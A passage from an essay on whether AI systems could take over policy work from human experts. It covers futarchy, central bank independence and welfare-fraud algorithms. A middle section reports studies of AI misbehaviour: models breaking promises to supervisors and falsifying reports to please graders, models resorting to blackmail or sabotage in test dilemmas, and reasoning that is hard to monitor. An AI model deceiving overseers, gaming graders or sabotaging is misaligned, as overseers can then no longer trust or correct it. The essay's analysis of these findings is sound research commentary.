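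Brennan also doubts that citizens think any better about values than about facts, since bias and party loyalty distort both. He mentions university students who fail to grasp basic political philosophy even when their grades depend on it. But a person can do badly in a philosophy course and still know how much a month without income would hurt. And even if most people do reason poorly about values, a state that wanted to give better reasoners more power would still lack an acceptable way to identify them.

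Brennan's other concern, which is harder to answer, is that citizens ranking economic growth against environmental protection need to know how much of one they would lose by pursuing the other. In principle, they could decide every trade-off in advance without knowing which combinations are possible. But few people could say whether $50 or $150 is the right figure for an honest claimant's trouble before learning what a check involves and how many people it would affect.

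### Kitcher's well-ordered science

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher of science Kitcher calls science well-ordered when its research agenda, methods and applications match what ideal deliberators representing the range of outlooks in a society would choose. These deliberators revise their initial preferences after learning from experts what each line of research might reveal and listening to one another's needs. They then agree on priorities or, if they can't, vote. Experts estimate each project's chances of success, and scientists pursue the chosen projects as efficiently as they can within moral limits the deliberators set.

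Kitcher distinguishes this from "vulgar democracy", his term for a vote on research by people who know little about it. Such voters might spend everything on cures for famous diseases and nothing on the basic biology needed to develop them. Kitcher develops the theory further in *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011). Prijić-Samaržija classifies this later version as a search for consensus, in which citizens adjust their beliefs through repeated exchanges with people who know more.

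Kitcher thus has an answer to Brennan's worry about trade-offs, but his ideal deliberation need not take place. Research only has to match what that deliberation would have produced, and somebody has to judge what that is. If a government acted on this judgment, critics could object that even a perfect forecast of an election can't replace the election. If real citizens deliberate instead, the experts who teach them about the options gain some influence over their priorities. Christiano accepts some influence of this kind too, since he lets experts filter out aims that conflict with scientific findings.

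### Hanson's markets in place of experts

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson blames much of the difference in wealth between countries on bad policies that knowledgeable people opposed at the time. He argues that putting these people in charge wouldn't work, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. He proposes futarchy, a form of government in which people "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define national welfare and oversee its measurement, and betting markets would estimate which policies would raise it.

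The process starts with a vote on a formula. Representatives might begin with gross domestic product and add measures of health, leisure, happiness, inequality and the environment, giving each a weight. Hanson calls the result GDP+. An agency later measures it to give a definite number for settling bets.

Suppose someone then proposes a national railway. Two markets open where traders buy and sell a contract that will pay one dollar for each point of the welfare index ten years later. Trades in the first market count only if the railway goes ahead, and trades in the second count only if it doesn't. If the contract trades at $62 in the first market and $59 in the second, traders expect welfare to be three points higher with the railway. Under Hanson's rule, a proposal becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would increase expected welfare. If three points is a clear enough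 difference, the railway becomes law and everyone in the second market gets their money back. If the index stands at 65 after ten years, a trader who bought at $62 gains $3 and the seller loses $3.

In the notation used earlier for the best means, each price estimates the sum of P(o | m) × V(o) over all outcomes. Voters set V, and traders produce the estimate without having to explain it. Hanson's scheme does not need the solidarity Christiano describes, because even a trader who despises the public's aims makes money only by predicting correctly how far a policy would achieve them. Competition and sanctions are automatic, because anyone who spots an error can profit from correcting it and people who are often wrong lose money.

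Futarchy also gives voters the comparison missing from Brennan's example, an estimate of what would happen under the alternative. But nobody can check that estimate later, because bets on the rejected option never pay out. Citizens would have to trust it based on the markets' record elsewhere. Hanson notes that racetrack odds have been more accurate than racing experts, and that a market inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales. Forecasting events that will soon happen is easier than estimating how one law will change a nation's welfare over ten years.

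Organizations have begun to use such markets. CoinDesk (2025) reports that MetaDAO, an online organization that makes decisions this way, let traders bet on what the price of its digital token, META, would be if it hired Hanson as an adviser and if it didn't. Traders bet on a higher price if it hired him, so it did. The case shows that the mechanism can operate, but MetaDAO could use the price of its token as the measure of success. A nation would have to agree on a measure, which is the hardest part of futarchy.

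A higher price also need not mean that hiring Hanson would help. Proposals pass only when prices favor them, so passing is evidence of what other traders know. If traders expect the hire to go through mainly when somebody has good news about MetaDAO, they will pay more for META in that market even if Hanson would contribute nothing. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that no system of payouts can both reward traders for knowing what a policy would cause and let an organization act on that knowledge. Adopting some proposals at random would separate a policy's effects from the news that its adoption carries, but according to the essay, this either makes futarchy useless for decisions, fails to solve the problem, or lets the wealthy buy policies. Even if that conclusion is too strong, a government would need to know how much news had distorted a price before using it to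 make law.

Most decisions are too small to move an index of national welfare, so Hanson (2013), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, suggests that the national markets could approve general policies with narrower measures of their own. One such policy might be to build any stadium that markets expect to increase regional welfare, the stadium's profits, or the surplus in a later cost-benefit calculation. These measures embody different aims. A stadium with expensive seats would do better on profits, while one that local people can afford might do better on regional welfare. Yet the voters' representatives would choose only the national measure, and traders would decide which narrower measure serves it best.

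## Whether the case for human experts carries over to AI

Christiano's four safeguards depend on experts having colleagues, careers and political loyalties, and an AI system has none of these. Several reasons for distrusting experts therefore don't apply to AI, but neither does much of what keeps experts honest. Sætra's defense of AI technocracy relies on the absence of those reasons for distrust and attaches conditions to try to make up for the missing checks.

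### Sætra's replies to five objections

Two of the objections are that people may need a full political life to flourish and that they may reject a government in which they have no part. Sætra compares AI technocracy with present practice, and also answers that citizens could help design the systems. In the WeBuildAI project, people helped design an algorithm for a service that transports donated food. The service became more efficient, and its decisions seemed fairer. But these participants shaped the means as well as the aim, so the example supports a larger role for citizens than the proposal gives them.

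Another objection is that computers are not moral agents and so should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Sætra replies that this would rule out self-driving cars and even brake assistance, and that power cannot corrupt a machine that has no morals. On this view, the machine need not be a moral agent as long as some person or organization is responsible for its decisions. Sætra answers the related objection about accountability by suggesting that the law could hold the producers of AI responsible, or that a human council could supervise the systems.

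The remaining objection is that nobody can follow the system's reasoning. Sætra points out that politicians can't follow their economists' reasoning either, but can still judge a new tax system by its results. The philosopher John Danaher had already argued that living with a problem today is no reason to accept a more serious form of it. Sætra responds that AI technocracy doesn't have to be ideal, only better than what people have now. But results are hard to judge, as Brennan's example of the Full Employment Party showed. When unemployment doubles under a human economist's program, other economists can at least say whether the program was reasonable, which they can't do when nobody understands the reasoning behind it.

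Sætra requires a backup partly because many machine-learning models trained on normal behavior failed when the Covid-19 pandemic suddenly changed how people behaved. Sætra also wants close supervision because most companies that build such systems aim to maximize profit. In a later podcast interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, Sætra said that societies always mix technocracy with democracy but should be wary of going "all out".

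### Advantages over human advisers

Špecián (2024), in *Machine Advisors*, compares language models with the human experts who advise democratic assemblies. Interest groups offer these experts money for helpful testimony, colleagues expect solidarity from them, and ideology can distort their advice. Špecián cites research finding that economists with stronger ideological commitments express more confidence on ideologically charged questions. A model has no career or investments to protect. Špecián doesn't consider its advice value-neutral, but argues that its biases at least don't come from financial interests of its own. However, its developer does have financial interests and decides how to train it.

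AI can also treat like cases alike. Two caseworkers may disagree about whether a hospital stay excuses a late form, and a tired caseworker may decide differently than they did last week. A fixed rule or a predictive score gives the same result for the same record. Language-model agents are less dependable, because their output can vary with the wording of a claimant's letter or with randomness in how they generate text. But a consistent system also repeats its mistakes in every similar case.

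Models are also easier to question than human experts, who are scarce and many of whom find it hard to explain their field to people who don't share their background. A legislator can ask a model to explain an economic theory in plain language, then ask twenty more questions at any hour. Špecián made this argument about the models of 2023, and it is stronger for today's. The argument covers a model's explanations of a subject, but not whether a model can accurately explain its own decisions.

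### Solidarity and what training instills

The AI equivalent of the union's economist would be a system trained to hold the citizens' aims. Developers choose what to train a system on, a power no union has over its economist. But it can be hard to tell what the system has learned.

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model might learn to do what its users and developers want, or just whatever the grader rewards. If the grader rewards the right things, the model behaves the same way in both cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell these cases apart by training models on false information about their graders.

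Researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only with a certain tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. Copies from late in the run broke the promise 87 percent of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent if they had learned that it rewards honesty. For copies from early in the run, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

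The researchers also ran 14 coding tests in which the grader and another authority preferred different styles of code. The grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that the honesty result also held in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

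These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't describe the model OpenAI released, but they show that training for ability alone can make a model's honesty depend on what it has learned about its grader. In a benefits agency, a grader might score a system on how much money it recovers and how many claimants complain. A system that had learned to pursue the score would be considerate to people who complain, but might not be considerate to people too ill or frightened to complain.

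Other evidence suggests that training can instill values that persist in new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude models, made by Anthropic, sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage. Training one model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced its misconduct rate only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much text.

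They got the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of that larger amount of text by training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. This model also did better on a broader audit of its behavior, whereas training on close copies of the test did little to improve behavior elsewhere. Anthropic's wider experience is more mixed. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training, meant to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

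The values in these experiments came from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could adopt different values after identical fine-tuning if they had first trained on different descriptions of their intended behavior. A government could in principle supply a description based on its citizens' aims, but citizens would still need evidence that the training had worked. Workers can watch what their economist does over the years, including when loyalty goes against the economist's own interests. With AI, they would have to rely heavily on tests, and a system that has learned to please graders may pass them. For now, AI therefore offers a weaker form of solidarity than a trusted human expert does.

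### Overlapping understanding and what outsiders can check

AI can strengthen Christiano's chain of explanation by restating an argument for analysts, politicians and citizens in turn. An analyst can check that argument without knowing how the system arrived at it. For example, if a system recommends texting claimants before the reporting deadline, the agency can text a random half of them and compare the number of wrong payments in the two halves, as it would to test a human economist's recommendation.

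Thousands of small decisions about individual claimants are harder to check this way, because few of them come with an argument that anyone will read. Outsiders then need to know what the system is responding to. One source of evidence is its written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Lindsey warns that this evidence may be getting worse, because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

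Interpretability researchers look inside the model instead. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to focus on explaining a model's mechanisms completely. That proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes safety work that can help within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Researchers have made good progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses monitors based on them, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

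Such monitors can already find things missing from a model's written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite one that examined Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training. In about 5 percent of sampled episodes, it found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, even where the instructions didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

New tools let researchers examine an AI model's internals more closely than anyone can examine an economist's brain, so outsiders may eventually understand an AI adviser's motives better than a human adviser's. At present, outsiders can check an economist more easily. An analyst who knows some economics can often tell when an economist is bluffing, but the new tools require access to the model's internals, which for commercial models is mostly limited to the developer's own staff.

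### Competition between models that share errors

AI should make competition cheaper, since an opposition party that can't afford a team of economists could have a model search the government's forecast for missing costs. Špecián suggests having models debate each other before an assembly and write dissenting opinions. A model doesn't need political convictions to look for the other side's mistakes, because a party can tell it which side to take.

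The benefit depends on whether rival models miss different flaws. Suppose each of two advisers overlooks a serious flaw in one policy out of ten. If their oversights are independent, both will miss the flaw in one policy out of a hundred. But if the second adviser misses half the flaws the first one misses, both will miss the flaw in one policy out of twenty.

Kim, Garg and colleagues looked for shared errors among more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

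These models are now old, and current ones make fewer mistakes on such questions. Their remaining mistakes may still be correlated, and the pattern in 2025 gives some reason to expect that they are. Human experts share errors too, because they learn from the same textbooks and feel pressure to agree with colleagues. The study didn't compare models with people, so it doesn't show which would make better rivals in a policy debate. It does show that buying advice from two companies doesn't guarantee two independent opinions. AI makes criticism far easier to obtain, but an agency should be slow to treat agreement between models as confirmation.

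### Sanctions without a career to lose

Dismissing an expert removes someone who has failed and warns others to be careful. Removal can be easier with AI, since an agency can withdraw a faulty system from every office overnight if it has kept an older version or enough staff to do the work, as Sætra's condition about backup requires. But it is harder to warn other AI systems this way, because a model has no reputation or pension to lose.

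Developers can retrain a model that misbehaves. Højmark and colleagues caution that retraining may change only what the model has learned about which behavior earns a reward, not its underlying preferences. Fear of dismissal can similarly teach people to hide their mistakes. But an AI's training both penalizes misbehavior and is supposed to instill loyalty to citizens' aims, so a single failure in training can undermine two of Christiano's safeguards.

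*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a more general version of this problem. It argues that checks on authority that work independently in human institutions would weaken together under a superintelligent system, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee it. A benefits agency needs a far less capable system, but if it can't tell why that system flagged a claimant, it will also have trouble judging the system's loyalty, comparing it with a rival and deciding whom to penalize.

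Penalties meant to deter have to fall on people and organizations. Sætra suggests making producers liable, which suits faults in the model itself. But if an agency sets the weight on an honest claimant's burden at $50 when the legislature wanted $150, the agency should answer for it, because the developer had no part in that choice. Liability also gives developers a reason to conceal faults, so outsiders need a way to find them.

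### Assessors inside the laboratories

In late 2026, AI developers began admitting outside researchers who might monitor models much as Christiano's networks of scientists monitor policies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward.

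For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, but they also approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Readers of a favorable report need to know what the assessors couldn't examine, and Apollo's agreement lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

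The access is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had spoken of "employee level" access and that many safety researchers think the program falls far short. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the program and the choice of assessors but says the program doesn't meet Altman's pledge, which followed a similar one by Anthropic.

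Embedded assessors can see more of a model than most outside experts see of a human adviser's work. But they need the company's agreement to be there, and their reports can embarrass the company without forcing it to change anything. They also study the model before a benefits agency has given it an aim, so someone else would have to check whether the agency's system burdens honest claimants more than the legislature intended.

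## Central banks as a test of fixed aims and free means

Central banks are the closest thing democracies already have to the proposed division of labor. Many have an inflation target, and unelected experts decide how to reach it. Anyone can later check the inflation rate to see how they did. If fixing the aim and leaving the means free can work anywhere in government, it should work here.

### Goal independence and instrument independence

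The economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished two kinds of central bank independence in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994). A central bank has *goal independence* if it can set the final goals of monetary policy, for instance by deciding that stable prices matter less than stable output. It has *instrument independence* if it can choose how to pursue its goals.

Suppose a government tells its central bank to keep inflation at 2 percent a year, and inflation rises to 4 percent. The bank can raise its interest rate, which makes borrowing more expensive, so people and firms spend less and prices rise more slowly. The bank has instrument independence because it may choose whether to raise the rate by a quarter of a point or a full point, but it lacks goal independence because it may not decide that 4 percent inflation is good enough.

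Debelle and Fischer's model case was the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, whose governor had a contract with the government that specified the inflation goal and allowed for supply shocks. The US Federal Reserve had considerable goal independence because its mandate was so vague. The economist Robert Hall, commenting on the paper, mentioned the option of treating central bankers "as technicians, charged with maximizing the objective function we assign them", which is almost exactly the job the proposal gives AI.

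The Fed now has a numerical inflation target, which it chose itself. CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026) reports that the Fed raised interest rates in September 2026 for the first time in more than three years. Carter (2026), in *Trump rips 'hostile' Fed board after interest rate hike but defends Warsh*, quotes the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, as saying that the increase would help inflation return to "the committee's 2% goal". The president had wanted lower rates.

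Three months earlier, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court had refused to let President Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, while her lawsuit continued. The Court relied on the narrow ground that Trump hadn't given Cook notice and a chance to respond. But it also held that the governors' protection from removal is constitutional, because monetary policy should be free of political interference. On the same day, as DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains, the Court let presidents dismiss the heads of most other independent agencies at will. Since the Fed chose the 2 percent inflation goal as well as the interest rate, the ruling protects both choices from the president, though Congress could still set a numerical goal by law.

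### What an inflation target leaves undecided

Even a government that sets the number hasn't fully settled the aim. After a burst of inflation, a central bank has to decide how quickly to bring it down, and a faster return usually means a deeper recession. Debelle and Fischer express society's aim as a loss function, an objective function that the bank should make as small as possible. A simplified version is:

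loss = (inflation − target)² + w × (shortfall in output)²

Here w is the weight on lost output. Suppose inflation is 5 percent and the target is 2 percent. A harsh policy would cut inflation to 2 percent within a year but leave output 3 percent below normal. A gentler one would cut inflation to 4 percent and leave output 1 percent below normal. If w is 0.25, the harsh policy has a loss of 2.25 and the gentler one 4.25, so the bank should choose the harsh policy. If w is 1, the losses are 9 and 5, so it should choose the gentler one. The better policy changes at a w of 0.5, even though the target stays at 2 percent.

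Early research suggested that this weight was little cause for concern, because industrialized countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no slower growth. Debelle and Fischer were skeptical, partly because of Germany, whose Bundesbank was famous for its independence. In the early and mid-1980s, Germany lost output worth about 3.6 percent of GDP for each percentage point by which it reduced inflation, compared with 1.8 percent in the United States. They concluded that the trade-off between inflation and output is real and that a bank isolated from political pressure should not settle it.

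Their evidence for a lasting trade-off is thin, since it comes from two countries and their own wider regressions didn't show one. But they assumed that inflation and output conflict in the short run, and believed that every central bank did too. A government that announces a target but leaves out w therefore lets the bank decide part of the aim. It can take back some of that decision through its choice of central banker. The economist Kenneth Rogoff had proposed appointing someone who dislikes inflation more than most people do, which roughly sets the weight through that person's known character.

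### Tucker's conditions for delegation

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked when a democracy may give power to an agency that elected politicians can't direct from day to day. *Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2018) starts from the worry that too much government power lies in unelected hands. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker explains that expertise alone doesn't justify giving an agency such power, because experts can publish their advice and let politicians decide.

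Tucker's better reason is that politicians have trouble keeping some promises. Suppose a government promises low inflation and workers accept modest pay rises because they believe it. The government can then let prices rise faster than it promised, which makes labor cheaper and raises output for a while. Workers learn to expect this and demand bigger raises, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra output. An agency can make the promise believable if its leaders don't face elections and their reputations depend on low inflation.

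Tucker's full list, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints, has seven conditions. After wide public debate, a legislature may delegate to an insulated agency only if:

1. It can specify the goal.
2. The public's preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost.
3. Politicians could not credibly commit to the policy themselves.
4. The agency's instruments can be expected to work, and experts outside the agency can judge how it uses them.
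5. The agency won't have to make major choices about distribution or social values, or shift much political power.
6. The legislature can oversee both the agency's performance and the arrangement itself.
7. Society can offer the agency's leaders enough esteem to hold them to the goal.

If an agency has several objectives, Tucker wants the legislature to rank them strictly, so that the agency never sacrifices any of a higher objective to gain more of a lower one. Such a ranking removes the need for a weight like w, but a bank that ranked inflation strictly above output would have to choose the harsh policy in the example, however deep the recession.

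Setting interest rates to control inflation largely passes this test. Statisticians can measure inflation, hardly anyone campaigns for higher inflation, and many economists outside the bank can criticize its decisions. *Money and Banking* points out that the Fed's goals are unranked, but still finds the case for its independence compelling. Jones Day (2026) notes that the Supreme Court's exception for the Fed rests on the history of independent monetary policy, and that several justices questioned how far the Fed may exercise executive powers under the same protection.

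Tucker's example of a failure is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American agency created after the 2008 financial crisis. Its objectives are vague and conflicting, and Tucker thinks its single director has too much power. *Money and Banking* adds that consumer protection is politically contentious and that it isn't clear how a legislature should judge the bureau's performance. *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book in The American Interest, argues that when goals conflict, delegation only moves the choice of who gains and who loses to someone else.

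The benefits agency in the earlier example would fail Tucker's conditions for similar reasons. Its instruction contains two unranked goals, voters disagree about how to balance them, and every threshold affects who bears the hardship. But the conditions apply to agencies that politicians can't overrule, and a benefits agency can use AI while remaining under a minister who can quickly change the threshold. Tucker similarly thinks it is right that politicians can influence the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, because it has to trade off competing values. Failing the conditions is therefore a reason to keep the system under a minister's control, and counts against using AI only if ministers can't understand or change what the system does.

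Tucker rejects Wilson's neat separation of politics from administration and holds that only politics can determine what counts as political.

### Bond purchases and the German Constitutional Court

After the 2008 crisis, many central banks ran out of room to cut interest rates and turned to buying bonds with newly created money. This raises bond prices and lowers long-term interest rates, which encourages spending and pushes inflation up toward the central bank's target. By November 2019, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks of the euro area held almost €2.1 trillion of securities under one such program, the Public Sector Purchase Programme. The ECB's target of inflation "below, but close to, 2%" hadn't changed, and the ECB, like the Fed, had chosen its target itself.

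The bond purchases affect people differently. If interest rates fall by one percentage point, a family with €20,000 in savings loses €200 a year, while a family with a €200,000 variable-rate mortgage saves €2,000. Houses and shares tend to rise in value, which benefits their owners, and tenants hoping to buy a home have to save for longer. An ordinary interest rate cut has similar effects, but they were harder to ignore with bond purchases, which were enormous, went on for years, and relied on a tool whose effects economists understood less well. Tucker argued that powers of this kind make the standard defense of central bank independence insufficient.

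German citizens challenged the program in court, and on May 5, 2020 they partly won. The Federal Constitutional Court's summary, *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), lists effects on shareholders, tenants, property owners, savers and holders of insurance policies. It adds that low rates keep unviable companies in business and that governments can borrow more cheaply. The ECB had stated that inflation was still below target and that no milder measure would be enough. The court held that the ECB should also have identified the program's economic side effects and weighed them against its benefit for the inflation target, and found no evidence that it had.

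The court wanted the ECB to show that it had weighed the harm of the purchases against their benefit. It did not rule that the harm was greater or that the purchases were illegal financing of governments. Unless the ECB adopted a new decision within three months showing that the effects were proportionate, the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part.

The EU's Court of Justice had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2018, holding that the program was within the ECB's powers. It gave the bank wide room to choose means in pursuit of its aim, asking only whether the ECB had made a "manifest" error or whether the program's disadvantages were "manifestly" disproportionate. The German judges called this reasoning incomprehensible and refused to follow it. They said it disregarded the program's actual economic effects, and they wanted the bank to account for effects beyond its aim.

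The German court was right that a target can't justify unlimited side effects, but its remedy is odd under the division of labor. It told an unelected council to balance savers against shareholders and tenants against owners, which is the kind of choice Tucker's fifth condition reserves for elected politicians. A commentary published by Just Money also objected that making the ECB consider German savings accounts "cloaks German hegemony in the mantle of democracy", since the bank serves the whole euro area.

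The dispute ended without a clear winner on the substance. Three days after the judgment, the Court of Justice replied that only it can rule that an EU institution has broken EU law, according to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dismissed two attempts to enforce its ruling, as it announced in *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution* (2021). The European Commission began proceedings against Germany in June 2021 and dropped them that December, according to Giegerich's *All's well that ends well?* (2021). By then Germany had formally affirmed the primacy of EU law, as EU Law Live's *PSPP* reports.

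Documents meant to show how interests were weighed appeared, but Bündnis Bürgerwille (2021), a campaign group opposed to the purchases, complained that most were secret and that even the German court hadn't seen them. If so, citizens learned that somebody had weighed their interests but not how much each one counted.

### An AI system with a numerical target

A legislature could give an AI system a target too. The payment error rate in American food aid is already close to being one. If the results are published, voters and journalists can see whether a system is meeting its target without understanding how it works. Legislators can compare different states' systems, and can ask separately whether a system is missing its target and whether the target is a good one.

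These are real advantages, but the food aid target is a worse guide than an inflation target. A state could improve its error rate by wrongly refusing difficult cases, but a central bank has no comparable way to improve the inflation rate. A central bank also makes only a few large decisions a year, so outsiders can discuss each one, whereas a benefits system makes thousands of small ones. Its overall error rate could look excellent while one group, such as people with irregular earnings, was checked repeatedly.

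Central bankers also use judgment about how strictly to pursue their targets. Debelle and Fischer warn against a bank that is "monomaniacal about inflation", and most central bankers know that a government asking for 2 percent doesn't want them to cause a depression to reach it. An optimizer given only the target would set w to zero. But its designers could publish w, which central banks usually don't do. A government could also use the German judgment as a model and require a forecast of how each policy would affect savers, tenants and other groups before the system adopts it. Elected politicians would then have specific effects to accept or reject.

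Many areas of policy have no agreed numerical target. Tucker observes that the public is deeply divided over environmental policy. Financial stability has wide support, but *Money and Banking* notes that American law doesn't specify how much of it the public wants. Tucker suggests that a legislature could specify how often it is prepared to risk a severe crisis. That would give regulators a target, but it would take decades to check whether they had met it because severe crises are rare.

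A measurable target isn't always enough either. Mökander and Schroeder's imagined tax system, which AI continually adjusts to reduce inequality, could have a published target and a standard statistic to measure it, but it would still fail Tucker's fifth condition because deciding who pays is entirely a choice about distribution. The economist Alan Blinder, whom *Money and Banking* quotes, observed that many democracies have independent central banks but all leave tax policy to elected officials.

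## Value judgments in objective functions, weights and thresholds

A central bank's loss function contains one weight, and if the government doesn't set it, the bank chooses it. A system that makes decisions about individual people involves many more choices of this kind. Its designers decide what it should predict, which data can stand in for what they care about, whose losses count and how much, what the system may not do, and how high a score must be before anyone acts on it. All these choices require technical knowledge, but they also include value judgments that better data would not settle.

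### What Amsterdam asked its model to predict

Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists its documents and code. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the model picked out benefit applications for investigation, a job caseworkers had done before. Investigators could then demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings or visit their homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

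Choosing to predict which applications deserve investigation was already a value judgment. A city could instead use similar data to predict who is likely to misunderstand the form and phone them before they make a mistake. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

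No database records whether an application deserved investigation, so the model also needed a proxy. The city trained it on the results of past investigations and admitted that labeling those cases had involved subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect foreign applicants, the model could learn the same tendency without anyone at the city choosing it.

The designers also had to decide whose outcomes mattered. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city wanted to prevent people from running up debts when they received money they weren't entitled to, to spare entitled applicants an unpleasant investigation, and to keep welfare affordable. Eligible people who never apply because they fear an investigation also lose out, but the model had no data on them.

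As for constraints, none of the model's 15 variables recorded an applicant's gender, ethnic background or any other characteristic protected by discrimination law. By contrast, Austria's employment service used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three tiers based partly on their gender and care duties (*Applied and Filtered*, 2026). If employers are reluctant to hire mothers, leaving out this information makes the predictions less accurate, but including it could let the employers' prejudice determine how much help a mother gets, and the accuracy of the predictions can't settle which is worse.

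Caseworkers make these value judgments too. A Boston Review (2024) review of Josh Simons's book *Algorithms for the People* argues that institutional decisions have always had high stakes, and that algorithms reveal them. When Amsterdam compared its caseworkers' work with its model's, the city could see that caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men.

### Deriving a threshold from the costs of mistakes

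Once a system gives each claimant a probability p of having a wrong claim, the agency needs a threshold for acting on it. Let A be the cost of a false accusation, which here means checking an honest claimant, and B the cost of missing an overpayment. Checking a claimant has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, because the claimant is honest with probability 1 − p. Leaving the claim alone has an expected cost of p × B. The agency should therefore check when

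(1 − p) × A < p × B, or equivalently p > A / (A + B).

The threshold is 0.5 if a missed overpayment and a false accusation are equally bad, 0.2 if a missed overpayment is four times as bad, and 0.8 if a false accusation is four times as bad.

Suppose an agency scores 10,000 claimants on how likely their claims are to be wrong. The scores are *calibrated*, which means that 30 percent of the people who score 0.3 have wrong claims, and so on for every score. 8,000 claimants score 0.1, 1,200 score 0.3, 600 score 0.6 and 200 score 0.9. Altogether, 1,700 claims are wrong.

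| Threshold | Claimants checked | Honest claimants checked | Wrong claims missed | Relative costs that justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 800 | Missing an overpayment is four times as bad |
| 0.5 | 800 | 260 | 1,160 | Both mistakes are equally bad |
| 0.8 | 200 | 20 | 1,520 | A false accusation is four times as bad |

All three policies fit the instruction to reduce wrong payments without burdening honest claimants. One minister could defend the lowest threshold because it catches more than half of the wrong claims and still leaves 87 percent of honest claimants alone, while another could defend the highest because it catches 180 wrong claims and burdens only 20 honest people. Taken literally, the instruction would forbid even the highest threshold, since it burdens some honest claimants. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes, but somebody would still have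 to compare A with B unless its predictions were perfect.

The weight in the earlier benefits example expresses the same judgment. Lowering the threshold there added 6,000 checks that found 600 wrong claims, so each extra check had a 10 percent chance of finding one. With B at $1,000, the average overpayment, A/(A + B) equals 10 percent when A is about $111, the weight at which the choice switched. A legislature that set the weight would therefore also have set the threshold.

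Research on the costs of errors may not narrow the choice of threshold much. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates from criminal justice that missing a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as wrongly labeling someone high-risk. In the formula, a ratio of 2.6 gives a threshold of 0.28, and a ratio of 15 gives about 0.06.

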